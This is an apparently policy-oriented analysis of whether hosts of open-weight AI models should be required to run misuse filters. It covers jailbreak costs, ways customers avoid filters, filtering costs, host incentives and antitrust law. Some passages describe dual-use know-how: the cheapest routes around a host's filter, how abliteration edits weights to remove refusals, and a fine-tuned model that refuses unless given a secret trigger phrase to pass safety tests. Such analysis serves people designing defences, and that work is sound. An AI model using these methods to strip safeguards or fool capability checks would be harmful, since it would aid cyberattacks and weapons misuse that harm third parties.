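The lack of updates may matter even more. FAR.AI says that the components of some successful attacks were on public forums and code repositories, where a person could find them in about fifteen minutes. Anthropic can retrain its classifier when a method becomes public, as it did within three weeks in June. If a host never updates its filter, people with no skill of their own can look up the method and use it against that host and every other host using the same classifier.

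Neither Anthropic nor FAR.AI tested a free classifier in front of a hosted open-weight model. Based on their results, I think such a filter would last closer to AISI's 10 minutes than to its seven hours.

### What a condition could require, and what hosts could share

An agreement could close part of this gap by requiring hosts to take some of the measures Anthropic takes. Other measures would be too expensive for each host alone, but hosts could share the cost.

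| Anthropic's advantage | What a condition could require | What a shared service could supply |
|---|---|---|
| A classifier trained on attacks | A minimum result against known attacks | One strong classifier for all members |
| Probes matched to the model | Little, since small hosts could not build them | Probes for the most widely hosted models |
| Frequent updates | Installation within a set number of days | Retraining after each new bypass |
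| Paid red-teaming | Regular outside tests of the live service | A joint bounty programme |
| Account bans | Suspension after repeated flags | Common rules for reviewing flagged accounts |
| Staff on call | A named contact and a repair deadline | A team that receives reports day and night |

Account bans are probably the cheapest measure for a host to adopt, and they matter because attackers rarely stop after one try. In November 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* put the chance that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons would succeed at 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 50% chance of at least one success after about 50 tries on the first model and 12 on the second. Real attempts are not independent, but suspending an account after ten flags still limits an attacker's trial and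 error.

A host that stores no prompts has little evidence for reviewing a customer's appeal against a ban. Bans are also less effective if people can easily open new accounts, so the condition might require hosts to check who is paying.

Updates are better suited to a shared service. Few hosts could keep a team to collect reports and retrain a classifier, but one team could do this for all of them. It could send each new version to the hosts to run on their own machines, so customers' text would not have to go to another company. However, a bypass of the shared classifier would work at every member until the team fixed it. Hosts that all use the same free classifier already have this weakness and have no one to fix it.

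The service could also give outside researchers one place to report what they find. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe reporting channels that differ between developers and confidentiality agreements that keep findings from the public. Researchers may also hesitate to report a jailbreak because looking for one can break the developer's usage policy. Dozens of hosts with separate rules would make these problems worse, so members should give the same written permission for good-faith testing.

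A condition would still need a pass mark. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* notes that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them across services. FAR.AI's approach is a practical start, because a tester could attack each host's live service with the same toolkit and budget. A host would fail if the tester found a universal jailbreak for less than, say, $1,000, and would then have a fixed time to repair it. That is more than it cost to jailbreak Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro but far less than the figure for the two strongest models, so hosts would have to do real work but would not have to match Anthropic.

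## How customers avoid a filter without defeating it

A customer who wants ransomware has no reason to pay for a jailbreak if the same model is available somewhere without a filter. They can change a setting, change hosts or run the model themselves. The table lists these options from least to most effort.

| Exit | Who can take it | Rough cost | Clause that could close it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch the filter off | Any customer of a host that allows it | Nothing | The filter stays on unless the host approves an exemption |
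| Move to a host that has not signed | Anyone who can open an account | From about $20 a month | A law that binds every host, signed up or not |
| Load a modified model on a dedicated endpoint | Someone who can deploy a model from a hub | From about $8 an hour | The host must filter dedicated endpoints too |
| Rent bare GPUs | Someone who can install the serving software, or has an AI agent that can | Up to about $8 an hour for a small model, and up to about $160 for Kimi K3 | Identity checks on people who rent GPUs |
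| Run the model locally | Anyone with a gaming PC, for small models only | The hardware | None that binds a host |

### Switching the filter off

Some hosts let any customer turn off the filter in the settings, and others apply it only to requests for which the customer turns it on. A customer with the manual can avoid the filter this way in a few minutes. Hosts can prevent this more easily than any other way of avoiding the filter, because they already control the software and can keep the filter on for every customer who lacks an approved exemption.

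The clause also has to cover ways to weaken or bypass the filter without turning it off. A customer can do this if the host lets them raise the blocking threshold, choose a mode that labels harmful text without blocking it, or send requests to a second address that skips the filter.

### Moving to a host that has not signed

Hosts of the same open-weight model are close substitutes. Most of the hosts that offered Kimi K3 on its first day charged the same price, and a customer of a marketplace like OpenRouter can switch hosts with a small change to the request. Someone blocked by one host therefore loses very little by trying another.

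Some companies advertise that their models don't refuse. A start-up called Abliteration released such a model at the end of August 2026, according to the Taiwanese news report *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (商傳媒, 2026). Abliteration made it by removing the trained refusals from GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese laboratory Z.ai. The company markets it for offensive hacking, security testing and agent testing, apparently to developers who find models like Claude Fable 5 too cautious. A subscription costs $20 a month (Mills, *AI Safety Removal Service Sells for $20 a Month*, 2026).

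Abliteration's models still don't write text about child sexual abuse or self-harm. A company like this might therefore accept a hosting condition limited to abusive material. It would be very unlikely to sign one that covered cyberattacks, because it sells help with offensive hacking. It could even gain customers from a voluntary agreement among other hosts.

Closing this exit therefore requires a law. Ansari similarly rates filters as a primary tool under domestic regulation but only a supporting one when the industry regulates itself. The United States has no such law yet. The federal government runs a voluntary safety review for new models, but it apparently excludes open-weight ones, according to MacCarthy's *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026).

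MacCarthy argues that American law could reach hubs like Hugging Face and cloud companies like Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but could not easily reach hosts abroad. For those, MacCarthy proposes cooperating with China and making safety rules a condition of access to the American market. A marketplace could also help by listing only hosts that comply. That wouldn't shut down offshore hosts that don't comply, but it would make them harder to find.

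### Loading a model stripped of its refusals

Someone who wants a model that never refuses can also download one and run it on a dedicated endpoint. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the hub held more than 6,500 models in July with tags such as "abliterated", "uncensored" and "heretic". These tags all mean that someone has removed the safeguards. Hugging Face removed one model marketed for cyberattacks, but many others stayed up.

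Abliteration, the technique that gave the start-up its name, is now the most common way to do this. The user compares the model's internal numbers on requests it refuses and requests it answers, finds a pattern that accompanies refusal, and edits the weights so that the model can no longer produce it. This needs much less computing power than retraining and leaves most of the model's other abilities intact. The American public radio station WYSU (2026) reported in May that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024.

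These counts show that someone who wants to misuse a model doesn't have to learn the technique, because someone else has usually done the work. They don't show how many people misuse the models. Many of the files are probably small models or several versions of the same one, and security researchers have good reasons to use them.

If a host runs one of these models, the host's filter may be the only safeguard left. The same can be true of an unmodified model. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations in tests by American and British government evaluators. A K3 customer who wants help with hacking may therefore not need to remove any refusals. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models.

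A dedicated endpoint for a small model costs about $8 an hour at Microsoft's prices. The customer's requests still pass through the host, so a clause could require the host to run an output filter that the customer cannot change. It could also require a short safety test before the host serves an uploaded model. Ansari considers capability tests one of the better defences against a fine-tuner because they can reveal that a model no longer behaves like the original. However, Ansari warns that a skilled adversary could evade them. For example, a fine-tuner could train a model to refuse harmful requests unless they contain a secret phrase. A test is therefore more useful for deciding which models need the strictest filter than which can go without one.

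### Renting GPUs or running the model at home

A clause requiring filters has nothing to attach to when a customer rents bare GPUs, because the provider never handles a request.

The cost depends heavily on the model. One H100 GPU is enough for Qwen3-32B. Kimi K3's files take up 1.56 terabytes, and an H100 typically has 80 gigabytes of memory, so K3 needs at least 20 of them just to hold its weights. At Microsoft's price of $7.91 per GPU per hour, 20 GPUs cost about $158 an hour. Bare GPUs are usually cheaper, since the customer does more of the work.

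The same $158 could buy a customer more than ten million output tokens of K3 from an ordinary host. Few casual misusers would want to rent 20 GPUs when a subscription elsewhere costs $20 a month, but a criminal group could easily afford them for a few days.

The most plausible clause for preventing this is an identity check on customers who rent GPUs. Ansari discusses an earlier proposal for the US government to require cloud companies to verify customers who develop advanced AI. Those customers are fairly easy to identify because they rent a lot of computing power for a long time. Someone who rents one GPU for an afternoon to run a small model looks like thousands of other customers. Identity checks would probably work better for the largest models, because an order for 20 or more connected H100s is more conspicuous.

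When a person runs a model at home, no company is there to check how they use it. A model with 32 billion parameters, compressed to four bits each, takes up about 16 gigabytes and fits on a high-end gaming graphics card. K3 is far too large to fit. A filter that makes a person switch from a hosted K3 to a model on a home computer therefore has some benefit even if it doesn't stop them altogether, because the assistant they end up with is much weaker.

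Governments could also try to restrict the model files themselves. MacCarthy proposes banning models that fail a safety assessment. He quotes an objection from Tony Peng, an AI reporter, who says that published weights spread around the world within minutes and a ban would only stop legitimate companies and researchers. MacCarthy replies that the same objection applies to bans on guns and child pornography, which governments impose anyway, and that driving a model underground would put off most ordinary users. Both can be right, because a ban would deter people who give up when their first search fails without stopping anyone who already has a copy.

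### What happens when a customer changes role

Ansari's analysis helps explain why the later ways of avoiding a filter are so hard to block. It covers twenty ways of controlling a model in use, from counting tokens to cutting off access. Fifteen rely on technology that at least one major provider already uses commercially. Ansari rates each control against adversaries with low, medium or high resources in four roles: developers, who train the model; deployers, who serve it or build it into a product; users, who send it requests; and fine-tuners, who retrain it.

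Filters come under "output filtering and capability gating", which can include checks on requests. Their ratings are:

| Adversary | Low resources | Medium resources | High resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Partial | Partial | Inadequate |
| Deployer | Adequate | Inadequate | Inadequate |
| User | Adequate | Partial | Partial |
| Fine-tuner | Partial | Inadequate | Inadequate |

A customer who takes one of the later exits moves to a different row of this table. Someone with medium resources who sends requests to a serverless endpoint is a user, and a filter gives partial protection against them. If the same person rents GPUs, without any change in skills or budget, they become a deployer and can turn the filter off, so the rating falls to inadequate.

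Most of the other controls have the same weakness. Thirteen of the twenty are adequate against a user with few resources, but none is adequate against a deployer with a state's resources.

The fine-tuner row understates the protection that a well-designed hosting condition provides, because it leaves out controls outside the model. A customer who loads a stripped model on a filtered dedicated endpoint controls only the weights, so the host's classifier, rate limits and power to suspend the account stay in place.

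Ansari also rates access control, which decides who may use a model, as adequate against users with medium resources, but rates filters as only partial against them. This supports combining a filter with account checks, since a person who can reword a request may still find obtaining a new identity inconvenient.

These ratings are informed judgments, not test results. A second rater independently assessed the readiness of seven of the twenty controls and agreed exactly on five, but did not check the ratings by adversary.

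### How much misuse the condition would prevent

A simple formula combines the exits with the accuracy of the filter:

share of misuse prevented = coverage × recall × (1 − displacement)

Coverage is the share of attempted misuse that goes to a host with its filter on. Recall is the share of those attempts, including reworded ones, that the filter stops. Displacement, as before, is the share of blocked misusers who succeed elsewhere.

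Suppose coverage is 0.8, recall is 0.7 and displacement is 0.6. Out of 1,000 people who try to misuse an open-weight model, 800 go to a host with a filter, which blocks 560 of them. Of those, 336 succeed elsewhere. The condition stops the remaining 224, or about 22% of the original 1,000.

The three values are only illustrative, and displacement is the hardest to estimate, but the formula shows where an improvement would help most. The share prevented rises from 22% to 25% if coverage increases from 0.8 to 0.9, to 26% if recall increases from 0.7 to 0.8, and to 28% if displacement falls from 0.6 to 0.5. Reducing displacement helps most here because the share of blocked people who stay blocked, 40%, is the smallest of the three factors.

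The answer depends on the kind of user. A careless user might ask for something harmful out of anger or curiosity and drop the idea when refused. A casual misuser will try another website. A determined misuser has a plan, is willing to spend money on it, and may choose an unfiltered host from the start. The next table gives plausible values for each group and shows the effect of improving one term at a time by 0.1.

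| | Careless | Casual | Determined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Recall | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Displacement | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| Share prevented | 50% | 22% | 0.8% |
| With better coverage | 57% | 25% | 0.9% |
| With better recall | 58% | 26% | 1.0% |
| With lower displacement | 56% | 28% | 2.3% |
| With perfect coverage and recall | 90% | 40% | 5% |

For careless users, the filter's recall matters most, closely followed by coverage. Few of them will go elsewhere, so the condition works about as well as the filter does. Keeping the filter on by default is especially valuable for them because they are unlikely to look for a way to turn it off.

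For casual misusers, displacement to other hosts matters most, so the useful clauses are those that make the next host harder to find or less convenient to use. A better classifier also helps, but even a perfect one on every signed host would stop only 32% of casual misusers. The rest would start at an unfiltered host or succeed elsewhere after being blocked.

Even with perfect coverage and recall, the condition would stop only 5% of determined misusers, because the rest would move to unfiltered alternatives. A host that spends heavily on a better classifier to stop this group is mostly wasting its money, unless other measures block those alternatives.

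An overall figure can hide this. If 700 of the 1,000 people were careless, 250 casual and 50 determined, the condition would stop about 409 people, or 41%, including fewer than one of the 50 determined people. If the main worry is a biological attack or a serious cyberattack, those 50 probably account for most of the danger.

Displacement also depends on how many hosts sign. If only a few do, a blocked customer has many alternatives and displacement will be high. It should fall as more hosts sign, but perhaps not by much until no well-known unfiltered host remains, because a blocked customer needs only one. Displacement may therefore be nearly the same under an agreement that covers 95% of the market as under one that covers 80%.

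The formula also counts moving as a complete success for the misuser, but someone who moves may lose time, end up with a weaker model or leave payment records that help investigators. These percentages may therefore somewhat understate the condition's benefit.

### A measure that travels with the weights

A developer can reduce some of this displacement by changing the model before publishing it. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced in October 2026. During training, Moonshot noticed the model getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that this skill came from security material in the general training data and from security tasks in the reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and is rewarded for succeeding. Moonshot removed security-related data from both stages and kept the general coding tasks.

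It then compared the released model with a version trained without the cuts. Each had to write working exploits for recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with its usual protections switched on. The models received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts at each task.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |
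| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as K3, so the additional training added far more hacking ability than the cuts removed.

Unlike a host's filter, this reduction applies to every copy of the model, including one on rented GPUs or in a criminal group's own data centre. Nobody can switch it off in the settings. Abliteration does not undo it either, because abliteration only removes refusals, and the model lacks some of the skill itself. Someone could try to restore the skill by fine-tuning on security material, but that would take more data and effort than removing refusals.

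A misuser can still switch to a different model. DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, which is also open-weight, solved more hacking tasks than the released K3.1 Pro, according to Moonshot's figures in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). K3.1 Pro solved about 10% fewer tasks after Moonshot's cuts, and a person who switched to DeepSeek would recover about half of that loss.

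Even so, a reduction of 5% to 10% compares well with the hosting condition, which would stop 0.8% of determined misusers in the example. The comparison is rough, because a failed benchmark task is not a prevented attack, and a determined person could make more than three attempts. The host's filter does much better against careless users. Since the two measures work on different people, a developer and its hosts could sensibly use both.

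The cuts might have done more if Moonshot had made them earlier. Kimi's launch post describes K3.1 Pro as a post-trained version of K3, so the new model inherited whatever K3 had learned about security. Casper and colleagues say that removing knowledge from a model after training is difficult, which is why much of the research on this method involves filtering the data before the first stage of training.

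That research is more encouraging for biology than for hacking. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which filtering significantly reduced a model's knowledge of dangerous biology, although one attempt on gpt-oss was ineffective. In one project, filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, but it discarded many harmless documents. Casper and colleagues leave open whether filtering can limit hacking, because attackers and defenders need much the same skills. Moonshot's result suggests that removing explicit security material is not enough when a model can learn much of the rest from ordinary code.

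## What filtering costs a host that competes on price

Moonshot paid for its cuts once, during training, but a host pays for a filter on every request, and nearly all of those requests are harmless. Artificial Analysis calls a guard model "a tax on every request" because it adds delay and expense but no feature that a customer asked for.

Filtering uses computing power to run the classifier, delays the first word, holds back answers until the classifier has checked them, requires staff, and loses customers who leave after wrong refusals. The first three effects are fairly easy to estimate because hosts publish prices and speeds for guard models. For staff and lost customers, I can only show what they would cost under stated assumptions.

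### Computing for the classifier

DeepInfra, a company that hosts open models, charges $0.18 per million tokens for Llama Guard 4, according to its product page *Llama-Guard-4-12B*. Checking a 2,000-token request and its 500-token answer therefore costs $0.00045.

A reasoning guard can be cheaper. Vercel's *GPT OSS Safeguard 20B*, a page on a marketplace that passes requests on to hosts, lists the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard from $0.07 per million input tokens and $0.20 per million output tokens. The host also has to send the policy with each request and pay for the guard's reasoning. If the policy takes 500 tokens and the reasoning and verdict take 200, a check costs $0.00025. This guard has more parameters than Llama Guard 4 but uses only some of them for each token.

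A small encoder should cost much less than either. Na estimates that LeanGuard needs about 100 times less computing than a reasoning guard, but this probably overstates the saving for long texts. The estimate assumes that the reasoning guard writes about 100 tokens and that each one takes as much computing as reading the whole text again, whereas serving software usually stores the results of the first reading and reuses them. Llama Guard 4 writes only a few tokens, so size is a fairer basis for comparing it with LeanGuard. Llama Guard 4 is about 30 times larger, which suggests a price of about $0.006 per million tokens for LeanGuard, or $0.000015 for the example.

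The next table compares these costs with the price of the answer. The prices for Kimi K3 and the OpenAI model are list prices, and the other two are illustrative.

| Main model, price per million tokens in and out | Price of the answer | Llama Guard 4 adds | gpt-oss-safeguard adds | Small encoder adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, $3 and $15 | $0.0135 | 3% | 2% | 0.1% |
| Mid-priced model, $0.60 and $2.50 | $0.00245 | 18% | 10% | 0.6% |
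| OpenAI model of September 2026, $0.10 and $0.50 | $0.00045 | 100% | 56% | 3% |
| Very cheap model, $0.05 and $0.10 | $0.00015 | 300% | 167% | 10% |

For K3, even the most expensive guard is a small cost. Moonshot's proposed revenue share of up to 30% would cost a host about nine times as much as that guard. For the very cheap model, running Llama Guard 4 costs three times as much as generating the answer, so no host could absorb the cost. But very cheap models are usually small and less capable, so an agreement could exempt them or let hosts filter them with a small encoder.

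These figures assume that the guard processes each token once. If the host checks the request first and then checks the answer together with the request, Llama Guard 4 processes 4,500 tokens and adds 33% to the price of the mid-priced model. Artificial Analysis points out that a guard can check both in a single call. This saves the host money, but the host can't block a harmful request before the main model answers it.

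A host that runs its own guard pays for hardware instead of the list price. Zaratiana and colleagues tested guards on one A100, an NVIDIA data-centre GPU, in batches of 16 texts. Qwen3Guard checked 19 texts per second, and GLiGuard checked 253. Microsoft charges $7.91 an hour for the newer H100. At that price, and ignoring the H100's greater speed, a check would cost about $0.00012 with Qwen3Guard and $0.000009 with GLiGuard. Long texts would cost more.

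### Long agent sessions

An agent usually sends the whole session back to the model at every step, so a guard that checks everything it receives will process the early text many times. If a session has *n* steps and each adds *m* tokens, the guard processes this many tokens in total:

m × n × (n + 1) ÷ 2

Suppose an agent takes 50 steps, each adding 1,500 tokens of instructions or tool results and 500 tokens of model output. The finished session is 100,000 tokens long, but the guard has processed 2.55 million because it reprocesses the whole session after each step. At Llama Guard 4's price, this filtering costs $0.46.

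The main model's input also includes the earlier text at every step, but hosts often give a large discount for text they have already processed. Vercel's page lists such text at a tenth or less of the normal input price for OpenAI models. With a 90% discount on that text, the mid-priced model would cost about $0.25 for the whole session. DeepInfra lists only one price for Llama Guard 4, and at that price the guard would cost nearly twice as much as the model.

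| What the guard checks | Tokens processed | Cost | Compared with the model's $0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole session at every step | 2,550,000 | $0.459 | 180% |
| New text at every step, and the whole session every tenth step | 400,000 | $0.072 | 28% |
| New text only | 100,000 | $0.018 | 7% |

Checking only new text is cheap, but the guard could miss a harmful project that a customer spreads over many steps. The middle option is a reasonable compromise. A hosting condition should specify how often the guard must see the whole session, because otherwise hosts have a strong financial reason to check only new text.

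### Delay and held-back answers

The delay a guard model adds depends more on how much text it generates than on how much it reads. In tests by Zaratiana and colleagues, Qwen3Guard took 426 milliseconds on a text of 64 tokens and 486 on one of 1,024. ShieldGemma is more than three times as large but took only 85 to 314 milliseconds, because it generates a single word. GLiGuard, which generates no text, took 26 to 73 milliseconds.

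A reasoning guard is slower. The cheaper of the two hosts on Vercel's page takes about half a second to produce gpt-oss-safeguard's first token and then generates 115 tokens a second. If the guard generates 200 tokens, its verdict takes more than two seconds.

A host can often avoid the delay from the input check by running it alongside the main model. The OpenAI models on the same page take 0.6 to 1.6 seconds to begin an answer, and Qwen3Guard would usually finish within that time. The host wastes some computing on requests the guard then blocks, but this costs little if the guard blocks one request in a thousand.

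Delay may matter less than it seems for some products. In *Quantifying the Safety Tax*, a personal blog post, Liu tested NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, which made three model calls per request. The median delay rose by 443 milliseconds, or 6.8%, which was too small a difference to rule out chance in that test.

The delay from an output check is harder to hide. At the speeds on Vercel's page, a model takes roughly two to nine seconds to write 500 tokens. If the host holds the whole answer until the guard has checked it, the customer sees nothing during that time. A chatbot user will notice the wait, but a program that needs the complete answer before it can continue is delayed only by the check itself, which adds half a second or less.

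The host could instead check the answer in blocks of 100 tokens and release each block once it passes. The customer then waits for only a fifth of the answer before starting to read. But if the guard rereads the request and the answer so far at each check, it processes 11,500 tokens instead of 2,500, which would add 84% to the price of the mid-priced model. Probes like Anthropic's would avoid this rereading, if the host could build them.

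### Staff, appeals and lost customers

The staff cost per request depends heavily on the size of the host. Suppose a small team to update the filter, handle reports and answer appeals costs $1 million a year. This adds $0.00008 to each request for a host with a billion requests a month. For a host with ten million, it adds $0.0083, more than three times the price of the mid-priced answer. A small host therefore has much more to gain from a shared service than a large one.

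Some classifiers are cheaper to update than others. Na trained LeanGuard on a quarter of the available examples, and its F1 score was still within 0.6 points of that of a reasoning guard trained on all of them. When a policy changes, a developer has to relabel examples for either classifier, but updating a reasoning guard of the kind Na tested also requires new written reasoning.

The number of appeals depends mainly on the false positive rate. With 100 million harmless requests a month, a rate of 0.1% produces 100,000 wrong refusals. If one in a hundred leads to an appeal and each appeal takes ten minutes, one full-time employee could handle nearly all of them. At Llama Guard 4's false positive rate of 11%, the host would need more than a hundred employees.

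Wrong refusals also drive customers away, especially those who run agents. If a filter wrongly blocks 0.1% of steps and the errors are independent, about 5% of harmless 50-step sessions will hit at least one refusal. At 1%, about 39% will. A business whose agent stops in the middle of a job may well try another host of the same model.

These losses can exceed the cost of running the filter. Suppose a host makes a profit of $0.001 on each of 100 million requests a month. Llama Guard 4 would cost it $45,000 a month, and a small encoder about $1,500. Losing 2% of its business would cost the host $2,000 a month, more than running the encoder. A host that has moved to a small encoder should therefore put improving its accuracy ahead of making it cheaper.

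### Two hosts selling the same model

Suppose hosts A and B sell the same mid-priced model and split 100 million requests a month equally. Each makes $0.001 a request before paying for a filter, and both would use Llama Guard 4 at its list price. If only one host filters, 10 million of its monthly requests move to the other, because the unfiltered service is faster and refuses fewer requests.

Filtering must also have some benefit for the hosts, or they would have no reason to consider it. Assume that if both filter, each saves $25,000 a month through a lower risk of lawsuits, scandal or a ban on the model. If only one filters, neither saves anything, because misusers just go to the other. The monthly profits are then:

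| | B filters | B does not filter |
|---|---|---|
| **A filters** | A $52,500, B $52,500 | A $22,000, B $60,000 |
| **A does not filter** | A $60,000, B $22,000 | A $50,000, B $50,000 |

Hosts A and B face a prisoner's dilemma. If B filters, A makes $7,500 more by dropping its own filter. If B does not filter, A makes $28,000 more by dropping it. B is in the same position, so both drop their filters and make $50,000, although both would have made more if both had kept them.

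The result depends on the $25,000 benefit. If the benefit were below $22,500, both hosts would make less with filters than without them and would have no commercial reason to sign an agreement. The public might still gain a lot from filtering, since most of the harm from a cyberattack falls on people who are not the host's customers. In that case, only a law or pressure from someone else would get hosts to filter.

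### What would change the payoffs

The hosts' incentives can change if they share a duty to filter that is expensive to break, if a common classifier cuts the cost of compliance, or if large buyers refuse to use unfiltered hosts. The next table shows A's monthly profit in each case. It assumes that the duty carries an expected penalty of $30,000 a month for not filtering, and that the large buyers account for 40% of requests and leave for closed models if neither host filters.

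| | B filters, A filters | B filters, A does not | B does not, A filters | Neither filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | $52,500 | $60,000 | $22,000 | $50,000 |
| Shared duty with a penalty | $52,500 | $30,000 | $22,000 | $20,000 |
| Free common classifier | $75,000 | $60,000 | $40,000 | $50,000 |
| Large buyers insist on filters | $52,500 | $40,000 | $33,000 | $30,000 |

With the penalty, A does better by filtering, whether or not B filters. But a host pays the penalty only if someone detects the breach. If a host has a one in ten chance of being caught each month, the fine has to be $300,000 to have the same effect.

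A free classifier makes filtering the better choice for A only if A expects B to filter too. This is much easier to solve than the original problem, because neither host gains by dropping its filter while the other keeps one. The hosts need some assurance that both will comply, but not a heavy fine. The subsidy doesn't have to cover the whole cost either, and in this example anything over a third is enough. A host that used a small encoder would be in almost the same position without any subsidy, if the encoder was good enough.

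Large buyers can make filtering worthwhile without an agreement between hosts. In the example, filtering is the better choice in every case if buyers with 40% of the requests insist on it. Banks and governments might do so for their own protection, but many software companies would rather have fewer refusals. A buyer may also want a filter only on its own chatbot, which would leave requests from the host's other customers unfiltered.

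All three solutions become weaker if some hosts stay outside. Suppose A and B have agreed to filter, and then a third host opens abroad without signing. It takes 10 million requests from each of them, and misusers can move to it, so the $25,000 benefit disappears. A and B now make $22,000 each. If they dropped their filters too and the three hosts shared the market equally, each would make about $33,000, so A and B would soon want to end the agreement.

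A free classifier would help here as well, because A and B would each make $40,000 while the third host stayed outside the agreement. Lower filtering costs make an agreement more likely to last when hosts that haven't signed compete with those that have, but they don't stop misusers from moving.

### Price gaps between real hosts

The game assumes that customers switch hosts easily. Kimi K3's nearly uniform launch prices fit this assumption. A host that raised its price by 3% to cover a filter would stand out, but it could probably absorb the cost instead.

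Prices for gpt-oss-safeguard itself fit this argument less well, because both hosts on Vercel's page still sell it at different prices. One charges $0.07 per million input tokens and $0.20 per million output tokens, and the other charges $0.08 and $0.30. For 2,000 tokens in and 500 out, the second host costs 29% more, a bigger gap than the 18% that Llama Guard 4 adds to the mid-priced model.

The more expensive host starts its answers in 0.2 seconds instead of 0.5, so some customers may be paying for speed. A filter slows answers, and most customers would not pay extra for it. Hosts of the same model can charge different prices, but this price gap is weak evidence that a filtered host could charge more. The comparison covers only two hosts, and Vercel does not give each host's share of the traffic.

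Marketplaces increase the pressure on price. Vercel lets customers rank hosts automatically by cost, time to the first token or how fast they generate text. A filtered host could fall behind on all three rankings even if no customer chose to avoid filters.

The same software could also help filtered hosts. Vercel already has a setting that sends requests only to hosts that don't retain data. A similar setting for safety filters would let large buyers require filters without negotiating with every host, and it would take the marketplace little work to add.

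The cost of computing is a poor reason to reject a hosting condition for the largest models, which are also the hardest for misusers to run themselves. It is a serious objection for cheap models if the condition requires a large guard model, and for long agent sessions if the guard has to keep rereading the whole session.

### Why an agreement raises antitrust questions

An agreement would solve the hosts' problem by stopping them from competing over whether to filter, but limiting competition this way could also get them into legal trouble. American antitrust law prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain competition, and customers could argue that the hosts had together made their service slower, more expensive and more restrictive.

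A current lawsuit makes a similar argument about AI development. Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California on 18 September 2026, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). The plaintiffs, who want to represent paying subscribers across the country, allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, which would reduce the value of the subscriptions.

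The alleged agreement took place largely in public. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to cooperate on slowing down, and the leaders of the other three companies responded favourably the same day. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the companies did not need to wait for an exemption before starting work.

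A filtering agreement would restrict much less than a slowdown, since hosts could still compete on price, speed and choice of model. It would also be much more explicit than a few public statements, so a plaintiff could easily prove that the hosts had agreed. The plaintiffs in the current case are challenging private agreements and say they don't object to companies asking the government to regulate AI or grant an exemption, which is another reason for hosts to prefer a law.

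Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price fixing, as illegal in themselves. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", by examining the actual harm and benefit to competition. They would probably judge a standard for filters this way too. But if the hosts also agreed to add the same filtering charge to their prices, the agreement would be much closer to price fixing.

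In November 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby group, asked a panel of antitrust experts whether an agreement to slow or coordinate the release of new AI capabilities should receive special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought government guidance would be useful, according to the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026). One suggested that a standard-setting organisation could deal with safety under existing law. Another warned that industries have a long history of using safety to justify standards that restrict competition.

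One expert raised the more difficult problem that a 1978 Supreme Court ruling might prevent courts from weighing a safety benefit against harm to competition at all. In that case, the Court rejected a ban on competitive bidding by the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings.

If that reading is right, hosts can't rely on the argument that filters prevent cyberattacks. They would need to show benefits to competition as well. For example, a common standard could help customers compare hosts, and a shared classifier could reduce small hosts' costs and help them compete with large ones.

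Hosts could get some certainty in advance by asking the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a planned agreement. A letter would not stop customers from suing, however. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issues similar advisory opinions. Several of the Chamber's experts favoured these options, although one had doubts about how well today's agencies would perform.

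The two agencies are also rewriting their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, last issued in 2000 (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *The Prompt*, 2026). A short example about safety standards in the new version would help hosts a good deal. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that AI companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

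Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, want Congress to pass a bill that would keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on AI security. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had at one stage secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill.

The Trump administration called the largest companies' attempt to get an exemption "moat-digging", an effort to keep out competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for more regulation while also seeking an antitrust exemption. Another senior American official was more open and said enforcers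 needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before judging them, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

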